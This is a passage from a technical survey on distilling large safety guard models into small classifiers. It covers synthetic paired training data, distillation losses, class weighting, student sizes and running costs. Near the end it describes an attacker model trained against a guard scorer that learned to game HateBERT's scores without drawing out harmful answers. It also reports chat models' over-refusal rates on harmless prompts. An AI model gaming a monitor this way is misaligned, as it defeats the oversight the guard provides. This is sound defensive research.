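| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Roblox Guard receives the policy as part of its input, so even the reduced model had the definitions of the unfamiliar categories. It still scored only 20.3% on Roblox's benchmark of 2,872 conversations labelled by policy experts. A small student without the policy in its input would have even less information about those categories.

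The ablation has two weaknesses. Removing the generated text also removed nearly half the training data, so some of the drop in scores may come from having fewer examples. The reduced model also failed to produce valid answers on HarmBench, and formatting problems could have lowered its other scores too. But a general shortage of data would not easily explain a drop of 59 points on Roblox's policy and only 2 points on BeaverTails. The most likely explanation is that public datasets contain little text about the things Roblox forbids.

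### Harmless text that resembles harmful text

About two-thirds of the examples that Nandwana and colleagues generated break the policy, and all of HarmAug's new instructions were meant to be harmful. If words like "shoot" appear mostly in harmful training texts, the student model may learn to flag harmless texts that contain them too. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?"

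The CPU recipe's simplest classifier, which relies on short sequences of words and characters, flagged 25.2% of 600 harmless prompts, many of them chosen because they resemble violations. Llama Guard 3, which labelled the classifier's training data, flagged 4.8% of the same prompts.

The WildJailbreak dataset includes harmless prompts phrased like attempts to trick a chatbot. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter chat model refused to answer 17.5% of these prompts. One remedy is to train on more harmless text of this kind.

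Choosing the right harmless text seems to matter more than having a lot of it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studied chat models that refused too many harmless requests. The researchers extracted from their harmful training data the phrases that triggered refusals, then wrote 248 harmless examples containing similar phrases. Training on these reduced wrongful refusals more than training on about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Guard models flag text rather than refuse requests, but they can also learn to react to particular phrases, so the result is encouraging for them too.

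### Pairs that differ in one element

A developer can also pair each harmful text with a harmless one on the same subject. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that name the same event or institution, where one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to argue for a cause. Training a chat model on these pairs sharply reduced its refusals of harmless prompts near the boundary. Adding a step to verify the pairs made no significant difference.

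*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, applies this idea to a guard model for prompts. Its policy has 2,940 subcategories, and each harmful one lists the legitimate uses that people are most likely to confuse with it. Arson, for example, shares words such as "accelerant" and "ignition point" with fire investigation. A language model writes each harmful prompt together with a harmless counterpart that has the same subject and vocabulary but a different intent.

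Of the 1.26 million texts in the corpus, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless texts close to a boundary, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests. The ordinary requests are included because a classifier can also wrongly flag everyday messages, which the near-boundary texts don't cover.

Generated prompts also tend to be tidier than what people type. If most of the harmful texts are generated and most of the harmless ones are real, a student model can learn to recognise the generator's style instead of the harm. HaloGuard's developers base each pair on a real prompt, so both texts match its length and tone. Their model with 0.8 billion parameters has an average F1 of 90.9% on seven benchmarks and a false-positive rate of 4.3%. The developers measured these results themselves, and the results reflect the whole training recipe, so they do not show how much the pairs contributed.

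Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, trained a 3-billion-parameter guard to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it promotes violence. A language model rewrites a safe text so that it falls into one harmful category but not a neighbouring one, then writes a question about each. For example, a text that encourages someone to burn down a house while people sleep inside gets "yes" for physical violence and "no" for the neighbouring category. Because the two questions about the same text have different answers, the guard has to learn which rule the text breaks, not just whether it is harmful. An encoder with a separate output for each category could learn the same distinction, provided its labels mark the neighbouring category as absent.

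The generated pairs helped a great deal on a set of categories that the team had designed separately from the training ones:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on Aegis 2.0, a public benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 88.5% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% | 87.1% |
| Blend of models | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% | 88.0% |

Adding the generated data more than doubled recall, but precision fell by 15 points, even though the method was meant to sharpen distinctions. The team recovered the precision by blending the weights of the model trained on all the data, the model trained only on public data, and a general chat model. The same language models wrote both the training and test texts, which may have made the test easier. The blended model had an F1 of 91.3% on another test written by different language models.

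The label in these pairs comes from the instruction given to the generator. If the generator is told to write a violent text but writes a mild one, the text is still labelled violent unless someone checks it. HarmAug avoids this by having Llama Guard 3 label the finished text, though the student then inherits Llama Guard 3's mistakes. A developer could compare the intended label with the teacher's and review the texts where they differ.

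### Choosing which texts to label

When there is too much text for the teacher to label all of it, the developer has to choose a subset. A common approach is to label the texts that the student is least sure about, on the grounds that it will learn more from a text it scores at 0.5 than from one it scores at 0.99. *LLM on a Budget* (2025) proposes a version of this for text classification in general. The method accepts or rejects texts at random, favouring uncertain ones, so the student does not have to score the entire collection each time.

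The randomness helps in moderation because a student can be confidently wrong. If it has learned to treat personal data as harmless, it will give those texts low scores with little uncertainty. A strict rule that selects only uncertain texts would never send them to the teacher, but random selection might.

Theory gives qualified support for preferring hard examples. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) analyses a simplified classification problem and finds that when data is extremely plentiful, the best strategy is to discard almost all of it and keep the hardest examples. The paper also shows that keeping easy examples can help prevent model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models are trained on other models' output, as they are in distillation. The hardest texts are probably the ones the teacher most often gets wrong, so it would be sensible to have a second teacher or a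 person check them.

Developers can also select from text that is already labelled, which shortens training but doesn't reduce labelling costs. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a paper on guards for AI agents, describes estimating how far each training example would move a model towards the right verdicts on a small set of target cases, then keeping the examples with the highest scores. *SafeLens* (2026) reports that a video guard trained on 48,000 selected examples outperformed guards trained on far larger datasets. Those examples are 2.4% of a dataset of 2 million, but the team selected them from the 6.5% that was public, about 130,000 examples, and so kept more than a third of the data it had.

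A cheaper method is to ask the teacher fewer questions about each text. *GLiGuard* (2026) had safe and unsafe labels for its training data but also needed harm categories, so it sent only the unsafe items to GPT-4.1 and recorded the rest as benign. In a corpus like da Cruz Filho and colleagues', where 68% of the texts are safe, this would save about two-thirds of the requests. The drawback is that the teacher never checks harmful texts that were wrongly labelled safe.

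### Keeping test text out of the training data

Public datasets often reuse each other's text. BeaverTails, for instance, takes its prompts from a dataset that Anthropic published. Training data from one dataset can therefore contain test prompts from another, and a student model that has memorised those prompts will score higher than it would on new ones.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues checked for duplicate prompts in two stages. They first standardised the text of each prompt and computed its hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts. When a training prompt matched a test prompt, they deleted the training copy. When a prompt appeared in both the commercial and non-commercial groups, they kept the commercial copy, so the comparison between licences would not penalise the commercial model.

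The optional second stage used MinHash, which estimates how many short fragments two texts share. It can catch a prompt with a few words changed, but it may miss a thorough paraphrase because the two texts share too few fragments.

Generated text makes leakage harder to control, because the generator may have been trained on public benchmarks and may reproduce parts of them. Calvi and colleagues used different language models and different starting texts for their final test than for their training data. HaloGuard's developers used only the training portions of benchmark datasets as style examples, and kept anything derived from them out of their own test set. Paired texts also need to be kept together, in either the training data or the test, because otherwise the student is tested on text that mostly appeared in its training data.

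Even without duplicates, a test that closely resembles the training data can overstate the student's accuracy. The 600 harmless prompts in the CPU recipe's test came from the same datasets as its commercial training text, although the team set them aside before training. The harmful test prompts came from five datasets that the students never trained on. The false-positive rates were therefore measured on more familiar text than recall was, and they may be higher on real traffic.

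## The loss that makes the student imitate the teacher

The student trains on the labelled texts in batches. For each batch, the student scores the texts, a formula called the loss turns its errors into a single number, and the training software slightly adjusts the student's weights to lower that number. The choice of loss determines whether the student learns the teacher's verdicts or its probabilities, and how heavily an error on a rare harm counts.

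### The standard objective

For one text, the usual distillation loss is

L = (1 − λ) · KL(p ‖ q) + λ · CE(c, q)

Here p is the teacher's probability that the text is harmful, and q is the student's. The label c is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one, and it can come from annotators, an existing dataset or the teacher's own verdict. The developer sets λ between 0 and 1. At 0, the student learns only from the teacher's probabilities, and at 1, only from the labels. The training software averages the loss L over the texts. Lee and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

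The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's:

KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

It is zero when q equals p, and it becomes very large when the student gives almost no probability to a verdict that the teacher considers likely. The second term is the cross-entropy on the label:

CE(c, q) = −[c ln q + (1 − c) ln(1 − q)]

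For a harmful text this is −ln q, which is 0.69 when the student's q is 0.5 and 0.05 when it is 0.95. Lee and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign. This must be a misprint, because minimising the printed version would push the student towards the wrong answer on every text.

### One blended target

For a yes-or-no verdict, the two terms combine into one. Expanding the logarithms and collecting everything that contains q gives

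L = −[t ln q + (1 − t) ln(1 − q)] − (1 − λ) · H(p), where t = (1 − λ)p + λc

H(p) is the entropy of the teacher's verdict, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It doesn't depend on the student, so training can't change it. Minimising the distillation loss is therefore the same as minimising ordinary cross-entropy against the blended target t.

Suppose the teacher gives a text a probability of 0.7, the label is 1, and λ is 0.5. The target t is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85. If z is the student's logit, so that q = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the gradient of the loss with respect to z is q − t. When q is 0.5, the gradient is −0.35, and the negative sign means that raising the logit lowers the loss. The gradient would be −0.2 if the target were the teacher's probability alone, and −0.5 if it were the label alone. The gradient shrinks to zero as q approaches 0.85.

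The effect of the blend depends on where the label comes from. If the label is the teacher's own verdict, as with the texts that Lee and colleagues generated, blending only moves the target closer to 0 or 1, for example from 0.96 to 0.98. A label from another source can contradict the teacher. If the teacher gives 0.96 and the dataset's label is 0, the target is 0.48, and the student learns to give scores near 0.5 to texts of that kind. A developer who trusts the dataset more than the teacher can raise λ.

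A student with several outputs has a loss for each. Na trained LeanGuard on the sum of three cross-entropy losses, one for each of its tasks. For students that write their verdict as text, he computed cross-entropy only on the answer's tokens, not the prompt's, so they learned only to produce the verdict.

### Temperature

Hinton and his coauthors divided the teacher's logits by a temperature, T, to soften the probabilities before the student copied them. With two classes, a teacher whose logit for "harmful" is z then gives that class a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T)). The standard method also divides the student's logits by the same T during training, then sets T to 1 when the student is in use.

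The table shows a teacher with a logit of 2 and a student with a logit of 0:

| T | Teacher's softened probability | Gradient on the student's logit | Gradient × T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.73 | −0.12 | −0.46 |
| 4 | 0.62 | −0.03 | −0.49 |

The gradient shrinks for two reasons. The softened probabilities are closer together, and dividing the student's logit by T also divides the slope by T. As *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (2026) explains, the teacher's signal would become negligible beside the label's at high temperatures, so developers multiply the KL term by T². (The formula for the blended target holds exactly only at T = 1, because at other temperatures the two terms use different versions of q.)

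*Subclass Distillation* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2020) restates Hinton's result that, at very high temperatures, the student ends up matching the teacher's logits directly. Raising the temperature can help when the teacher is very confident. At T = 1, logits of 5 and 8 give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.9997, which are almost the same target. At T = 4, the probabilities are 0.78 and 0.88, and the student can learn the difference. This is useful only if the text with the higher logit is more clearly harmful.

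### Hard labels against soft labels

Lee and colleagues chose hard labels after testing several temperatures on their teacher's logits. A temperature of 0, which turns every probability into a hard label of 0 or 1, gave a higher average AUPRC than every softened version. This is surprising because AUPRC measures ranking, and only soft labels show how the teacher ranks texts.

The way the team applied temperature may explain some of this. The team describes softening the teacher's logits but doesn't mention softening the student's. If the student stayed at T = 1, a teacher temperature of 4 would have pulled all the targets towards 0.5, training the student to output 0.62 where the teacher's probability was 0.88. That would differ from the method that Hinton and his coauthors proposed.

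The small number of classes probably matters too. Müller and colleagues argue that a hard label's information grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, while a soft label's information about how the teacher generalises grows in direct proportion to the number of classes. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports that soft labels can pass on a teacher's knowledge of examples that the student never sees. One of its tasks was addition modulo 113, which has 113 possible answers, whereas a safe-or-unsafe verdict has two.

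Guard models also tend to give extreme probabilities. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 datasets. On WildGuardMix's test prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had 90% to 100% confidence. A soft label of 0.97 is barely different from a hard one, since a student at 0.5 gets a gradient of −0.47 instead of −0.50.

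The guards were also wrong more often than their confidence implied. Liu and colleagues grouped each guard's verdicts by confidence and measured the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. For Llama Guard 3 it was 16.1% on prompts and 24.0% on responses, and they note that an error over 10% is usually considered poor. A soft label can indicate to the student that a verdict is doubtful only if the teacher was less confident in that verdict.

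A developer can correct overconfidence by fitting a temperature to gold labels, so that about 80% of texts scored at 0.8 are harmful. Liu and colleagues found that this worked well for responses, while a method that corrects a guard's bias towards one answer worked better for prompts. They were trying to improve the guards themselves, so their results don't show whether corrected probabilities would produce a better student. If Lee and colleagues softened only the teacher's probabilities, and one of their temperatures was close to the value that fitting would have given, their experiment already included roughly corrected labels, and hard labels still did better.

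Other experiments favour soft labels, even with two classes. Loo, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation*, trained a small language model, ALBERT-Base, on five two-class text tasks. They trained it once on each dataset's true labels and once on the probabilities of a larger ALBERT model. These are its accuracies, averaged over three runs:

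| Task | True labels | Teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87.7% | 88.7% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Amazon reviews | 86.0% | 86.8% |
| Tweets | 85.8% | 86.0% |

The gains range from 0.1 to 1.4 points. Müller and colleagues found a similar gain of 1.0 point on a two-class image task. Both studies compared the teacher's probabilities with the dataset's labels, whereas Lee and colleagues compared them with the same teacher's verdicts. Loo and colleagues also reported the best configuration of each method, which slightly favours distillation because it has one more setting to tune, the temperature. Even so, the results show that soft labels can still help when there are only two classes.

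Soft labels can also come from people, if several annotators judge the same text and the developer records the share who called it harmful. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) compared such labels with majority votes on several tasks, including toxicity, and tested the models on text from outside the training domain. Soft labels did better on every task except identifying parts of speech. A 60–40 split among annotators is direct evidence that a text is borderline, which is much stronger than the evidence a guard's score of 0.97 gives that a text is clear-cut.

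Softening the labels seems to add nothing by itself. Na trained LeanGuard with label smoothing, which moves every hard label the same distance towards the middle, for example from 1 to 0.95. Its average F1 was 82.88, against 82.90 with plain hard labels. Generalized cross-entropy, a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels, lowered it to 81.83. Any benefit from soft labels must therefore come from real differences between texts, and an overconfident guard's probabilities reflect few such differences.

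For a student of Llama Guard 3, hard labels are the better default because Lee and colleagues' experiment is the only one of these that used a guard as the teacher. But the teacher computes the probabilities anyway, so saving them takes almost no extra work. The developer can then train one student on each kind of label and compare the two students on a gold set.

### Categories and hidden states

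Another way to give the student more information is to divide the two classes into smaller ones. Müller and colleagues grouped the ten classes of an image dataset into two sets of five. A small network chose the correct set 89.1% of the time when trained on the two-way labels and 91.3% when trained on all ten classes. They also trained a teacher to form its own subclasses within each set, and a student trained to match them scored 2.3 points higher than the network trained on two-way labels.

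A moderation policy's harm categories can serve as subclasses. A student that has learned to tell self-harm from hate may also become better at deciding whether a text is harmful at all. *Subclass Knowledge Distillation with Known Subclass Labels* (2022) reports a similar effect in medicine, where a student sorted colorectal polyps into two classes. Learning known subclasses raised its F1 by 1.47 points over ordinary distillation. The experiment did not involve moderation, but category labels are easy to try with a teacher like Llama Guard 3, which already supplies them.

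The student can also copy the teacher's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes on the way to its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) points out that matching final predictions tells the student nothing about these intermediate steps. The developer adds a term to the loss that measures the squared distance between the two models' hidden states for the same text:

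‖a_T − W a_S‖²

Here a_T and a_S are the hidden states of the teacher and the student. W is a matrix, learned during training, that converts the student's hidden state to the length of the teacher's. The developer can leave W out if the lengths match, but they are unlikely to match when the teacher is a large decoder and the student a small encoder. Loo and colleagues warn that learning W often harms performance. The method also requires access to the teacher's internals, which rules out models available only through a hosted service.

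Matching hidden states as well as probabilities did slightly better than matching probabilities alone on three of the five tasks in the table above and slightly worse on the other two. On the image task of Müller and colleagues, matching hidden states gave the same 1.0-point gain as ordinary distillation. They point out that the student uses some of its limited capacity to copy details that are irrelevant to the verdict.

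Loo and colleagues got better results by using the hidden states to split each class into artificial subclasses. They found the directions in which the teacher's hidden states varied most within a class, and trained the student to predict where each text lay along them. On the same five tasks, this beat ordinary distillation by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Their method needs no matrix W and no retraining of the teacher, so it is probably the more promising option for a guard with open weights, although they didn't test it on one.

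### Weighting rare categories

A student with a separate output for each category is trained on severely imbalanced data. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had only about 1,300 self-harm texts in a corpus of roughly 97,000. A student that always answered "no self-harm" would be right on 98.7% of the corpus, and training with plain cross-entropy does little to correct this.

The team therefore multiplied the loss on texts that belong to a category by a weight, w:

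CE_w(c, q) = −[w · c ln q + (1 − c) ln(1 − q)], where w = √(N₀ / N₁), up to a maximum of 12

N₁ is the number of texts in the category and N₀ the number outside it. For self-harm, N₀ / N₁ is 95,700 / 1,300, or about 74, and its square root is about 8.6. The loss for missing a self-harm text is therefore about 8.6 times the loss for an equally confident false alarm. Without the square root, the weight would be about 74, and the 1,300 self-harm texts would count as much as all the others combined. The team used the square root and the cap to stop the rarest category from dominating training. The cap takes effect when a category makes up less than about 1 in 145 texts.

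To test the weights, the team trained TextCNN with and without them on the commercially usable part of the corpus:

| Measure | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, standard test | 0.422 | 0.251 |
| Macro-F1, adversarial test | 0.534 | 0.391 |
| F1, self-harm | 0.573 | 0.196 |
| Recall, harmful prompts | 48.7% | 26.0% |
| False-positive rate, harmless prompts | 16.7% | 9.0% |

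Removing the weights cut macro-F1 on the standard test by 0.171 and recall by 22.7 percentage points. The false-positive rate also fell, but the team attributes this to the student defaulting to "safe" and doesn't count it as an improvement. The figures support that reading, because recall and the false-positive rate both fell by a little under half, as they would if someone ignored almost half of the weighted student's flags at random.

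This comparison, like the team's others on TextCNN, uses one random seed and a very small student. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop in macro-F1, which is about eight times as large as the change from removing the label overrides. But the size of the effect may differ in larger students. TextCNN starts with no knowledge of language and has to learn the vocabulary of self-harm mostly from those few texts. An encoder such as DistilBERT has already learned from general text that "overdose" and "suicide" are related, so it may depend less on the weights.

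The fixed threshold of 0.5 probably accounts for part of the effect as well. Suppose a fraction r of the texts of some kind have the self-harm label. The score that minimises the weighted loss on them is

q = wr / (wr + 1 − r)

With w at 8.6, this reaches 0.5 when r is about 10%. The weighted student therefore flags a text when roughly one in ten similar texts involves self-harm, while an unweighted student flags it only when half of them do. Lowering the unweighted student's threshold to about 0.1 might recover much of its lost recall. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept every threshold at 0.5, so their ablation can't separate the effect of this shift in the effective threshold from any improvement in how well the student ranks texts. Comparing the two students' AUPRC would show whether the ranking improved, because AUPRC doesn't depend on a threshold.

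## The student model: size, architecture and running cost

The same labels can train very different students. The kind that needs the least compute counts words and takes about a millisecond per prompt on an ordinary processor. Encoders and decoders also use context, but they need more time and memory. A probe reuses numbers the chat model has already computed, so it doesn't have to process the text again.

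### Counting words

The simplest student that da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained turns each text into 200,000 numbers. Each number stands for a word, a pair of adjacent words, or a run of three to five characters. The number (x_i) rises with how often the item occurs in the text and falls with how many training texts contain it, so "the" counts for very little. The score for category k is

p_k = σ(b_k + Σ w_ki x_i), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

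Training adjusts only the weights w_ki and the offsets b_k. With seven categories, there are 1.4 million weights. At run time, the student needs only these parameters, its vocabulary and a basic processor.

The prompt "How do I kill a Python process?" shows the weakness of this method. "Kill" and "process" are too far apart to form a pair, so the student can only add their separate weights, and a large weight on "kill" may be enough to flag the prompt. The character runs help with misspellings, because "murderr" shares most of its runs with "murder".

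This student had a macro-F1 of 0.529 on the standard test, the highest of any student the team trained. But that test contains only harmful prompts, so flagging too readily does little to lower a classifier's score, and this student flagged a quarter of the harmless prompts in a separate test. On the adversarial test it scored 0.533, well below the encoder DistilBERT, which scored 0.618.

TextCNN and a BiLSTM, two small neural networks with no pretraining, did worse than a word-count classifier on both tests. The only students that beat the word-count classifier were pretrained on general text, and they beat it only on the adversarial test.

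### Encoders with a classification head

An encoder splits the text into tokens, looks up a vector for each one, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using the tokens before and after it, so "kill" has a different vector near "process" than near "neighbour". The encoder then condenses the results into a single vector, and a classification head computes scores by using that vector in place of the word counts in the formula above.

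At run time, an encoder keeps its weights in memory and processes the text once, however many categories it scores. It also has a maximum input length. LeanGuard, with a window of 512 tokens, matched a reasoning guard of about a billion parameters, but Na points out that most public benchmarks use short texts or put the decisive content early. The operator has to split longer texts into pieces or risk missing whatever lies beyond the window.

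### Small decoders

In a decoder, each token's vector draws only on earlier tokens. The developer reads the score from the probability of the verdict token, as with Llama Guard. The Qwen2.5 student writes its verdict in much the same format as Llama Guard.

A decoder needs software for generating text, and memory for both its weights and intermediate results. It makes one pass over the input, then a short pass for each further token it writes. A verdict of a few tokens adds little computation, but a guard that writes out its reasoning first needs roughly 100 times as much computation as LeanGuard. Some decoders, like the one that Markov and colleagues adapted, generate no text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes guards that Anthropic trained from a written set of rules. The guard that screens responses has an output layer that produces a score directly.

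Training even a small decoder in full takes a lot of memory, so da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept Qwen2.5's original weights fixed and trained a correction to them. This method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), expresses the correction to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, two matrices with an inner dimension of 8 hold 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Their correction had 8.8 million parameters, 1.75% of the model. The developer can add the correction to the original weights after training, so it doesn't slow the student down.

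### Size and pretraining

Lee and colleagues trained nine students of different sizes and designs on the HarmAug data. Each score is an average over three training runs and the same four tests as before. Some of each model's parameters are in the vocabulary table, which holds the starting vector for each token.

| Student | Total parameters | In the vocabulary table | Average F1 | Average AUPRC |
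|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-xsmall | 71 million | 49 million | 0.6442 | 0.7588 |
| DeBERTa-small | 142 million | 98 million | 0.6782 | 0.7950 |
| DeBERTa-base | 184 million | 98 million | 0.7093 | 0.8094 |
| DeBERTa-large | 435 million | 131 million | 0.7357 | 0.8362 |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 24 million | 0.6600 | 0.7601 |
| BERT-large | 335 million | 32 million | 0.6857 | 0.7835 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 39 million | 0.6867 | 0.7983 |
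| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 52 million | 0.7038 | 0.8160 |
| Qwen2 (decoder) | 494 million | 136 million | 0.6910 | 0.7064 |

Within each family of encoders, the larger model did better. The smallest DeBERTa fell furthest behind the largest on ToxicChat's real prompts, with an F1 of 0.43 against 0.63. On HarmBench the gap was only 0.04, so a developer who tested a tiny student on HarmBench alone would underestimate how much worse it was than a larger one.

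A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to its speed. The count includes the vocabulary table, which takes up memory but needs almost no computation because the model looks up only one row for each token. Without the table, the smallest DeBERTa has 22 million parameters and the largest has 304 million.

The choice of encoder matters about as much as its size. BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and DeBERTa-base all have 86 million parameters outside the vocabulary table, yet their AUPRC ranges from 0.760 to 0.809. That gap of 0.049 is larger than the 0.027 gained by moving from DeBERTa-base to DeBERTa-large, which has 3.5 times as many parameters outside the table. DeBERTa-base also beat BERT-large. It therefore makes sense for a developer with limited memory to try a better encoder of the same size before moving to a larger one.

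Qwen2, the decoder, had the most parameters and the lowest AUPRC. Its F1 was in the middle of the group, so it classified texts reasonably well but ranked them badly. Liu and colleagues found that decoders trained as guards tend to give extreme probabilities, so Qwen2's scores for flagged texts may have been too similar to rank them well.

One decoder is not enough to rule out the whole design, but two other comparisons also favor encoders. Na trained LeanGuard and a 1.24-billion-parameter Llama decoder on the same verdicts, without reasoning. The encoder averaged an F1 of 82.90 and the decoder 81.42. Na doesn't attribute the difference to architecture, because the encoder's pretraining was also more recent. In the CPU recipe, DistilBERT and the Qwen2.5 student had almost the same macro-F1 on the standard test (0.500 and 0.503), but DistilBERT did better on the adversarial test (0.618 to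 0.568).

The Qwen2.5 student wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts than DistilBERT (3.8% versus 10.3%). Some of this gap may come from the category weights in DistilBERT's loss, which make the model flag text on weaker evidence.

### Cost on a graphics card

Lee and colleagues ran their largest DeBERTa student, its teacher and WildGuard over the WildGuardMix test set on a rented A100, a data-centre graphics card:

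| | DeBERTa student | Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 435 million | 8 billion | 7 billion |
| Time per token | 43 microseconds | 173 microseconds | 722 microseconds |
| Peak memory | 3.4 GB | 28.8 GB | 22.6 GB |
| Cost of the whole test | $0.022 | $0.083 | $0.180 |

The student took 25% as long as the teacher to process each token and used 12% as much memory. It cost 26% as much to run, as one would expect when hardware is rented by the hour. The smaller DeBERTa students used 3% to 7% of the teacher's memory.

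The paper also reports that the student needs 0.6% of the teacher's arithmetic, but this probably exaggerates the saving. A common estimate is two operations per parameter for each token. That gives 16 billion operations for the teacher, not the paper's 124 billion, and would put the student's share at about 5%. By either figure, running time fell much less than arithmetic. Some of the work of running a model, such as moving data and starting each operation, doesn't shrink in proportion to the model.

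WildGuard has fewer parameters than Llama Guard 3 but took four times as long per token. The most likely reason is that it generates three verdicts, on the prompt, the response and whether the assistant refused. A developer who compares decoders by parameter count alone may therefore misjudge their speed.

A small student is also useful for testing a chat model before release. Developers can train a second model to write prompts that draw harmful answers from the chat model, with a guard scoring each attempt. This training took Lee and colleagues 17 hours and 23 minutes with Llama Guard 3 as the scorer, and 9 hours and 8 minutes with the DeBERTa student. Llama Guard 3 gave the attempts from the DeBERTa run an average harm score of 0.82, compared with 0.99 for those from its own run. Training with HateBERT, an older and smaller encoder, took 8 hours and 32 minutes, but Llama Guard 3 scored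 the resulting attempts at zero. The second model had learned to get high scores from HateBERT without drawing out anything that Llama Guard 3 rated as harmful.

### Cost on an ordinary processor

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues wanted a student that needed no graphics card. They timed theirs on a six-core desktop processor, an AMD Ryzen 5 5600X, sending one prompt at a time. They then repeated the test with only two virtual cores, to imitate a small rented server. These are the median times per prompt, with each student's macro-F1 on the standard test:

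| Student | Parameters | Desktop | Two virtual cores | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | 4 million | 0.4 ms | 0.3 ms | 0.451 |
| Word counts | – | 1.1 ms | 1.1 ms | 0.529 |
| BiLSTM | 4 million | 1.3 ms | 1.1 ms | 0.439 |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 7.6 ms | 8.3 ms | 0.499 |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 24.5 ms | 28.0 ms | 0.500 |
| Qwen2.5, 8-bit | 0.5 billion | 127.5 ms | 178.6 ms | 0.467 |

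DistilBERT takes 24.5 milliseconds per prompt, so it could screen about 40 prompts a second, or 3.5 million a day, on one desktop computer. The Qwen2.5 student could screen about 8 a second. The team didn't time the teacher, Llama Guard 3, so the table doesn't show how much faster the students are. They cite earlier work in which guard models with billions of parameters took several seconds per request on this kind of hardware.

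Running on fewer cores barely affected the smaller students' speed, and two of them became slightly faster. Models this small spend most of their time on memory access and software overhead, and coordinating extra cores adds to that overhead. Only the Qwen2.5 student does enough arithmetic to benefit from extra cores, and it took 40% longer with fewer.

The Qwen2.5 student in the table is quantised. Quantisation stores each weight as a small whole number, which is multiplied by a scale shared across a group of weights to recover the approximate original value. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from about −127 to 127. If the largest weight in a group is 0.5, the scale is about 0.004, and quantisation rounds every weight in the group to the nearest multiple of the scale. Half a billion weights take up about 0.5 GB at 8 bits, compared with 2 GB at 32 bits.

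In full precision, the same student had a macro-F1 of 0.503, so the quantised version scored 0.036 lower. The team attributes the drop to changes in borderline verdicts, though the quantised model also ran in different software, which might account for some of it. Developers should test the version they will deploy. The quantised decoder scored below MiniLM and took 17 times as long.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues judge DistilBERT the best compromise. MiniLM is three times as fast with nearly the same macro-F1 on both tests, but it flagged 20.7% of harmless prompts, twice DistilBERT's rate. The researchers consider the decoder useful mainly where the operator already runs text-generation software and wants one system for both generation and moderation.

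### Shrinking the guard itself

A developer can also make a small student by cutting down an existing guard. Meta did this with Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, which it released in 2024 for devices with little memory. Meta pruned the parts of the network that contributed least, used distillation from a larger model to recover some of the lost accuracy, and then quantised the weights to 4 bits each.

Four bits allow only 16 values, so rounding is much coarser than with 8 bits. Meta gave each channel (the weights that feed one output of a layer) its own scale. With one shared scale, a single channel with large weights would widen the steps between values for all the others, and many small weights would round to zero.

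The compressed model takes up about 440 MB, one-seventh the size of the original Llama Guard 3-1B. If the original used 16 bits per weight, quantisation accounts for a factor of 4, and the remaining factor of 1.75 must come from reducing the number of weights from about 1.5 billion to 0.9 billion.

This is small for a guard but still larger than DistilBERT, whose 66 million parameters take up 264 MB even at 32 bits. A shrunken guard has the advantage that it can already moderate, whereas DistilBERT has to learn moderation from the labels. But in da Cruz Filho and colleagues' tests, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard flagged 11.5% of harmless prompts before any compression, compared with 4.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version, although their macro-F1 scores were about the same.

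### Probes inside the chat model

As a chat model reads a prompt and writes an answer, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each token a score of σ(w · x + b), where x is the token's activations, and w and b are learned during training.

A probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the chat model has already computed. For a model with L layers and d activations per layer, a probe on every layer needs about 2Ld operations per token, or about 377,000 with 46 layers and 4,096 activations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, and Lee and colleagues' DeBERTa student needs 744 million.

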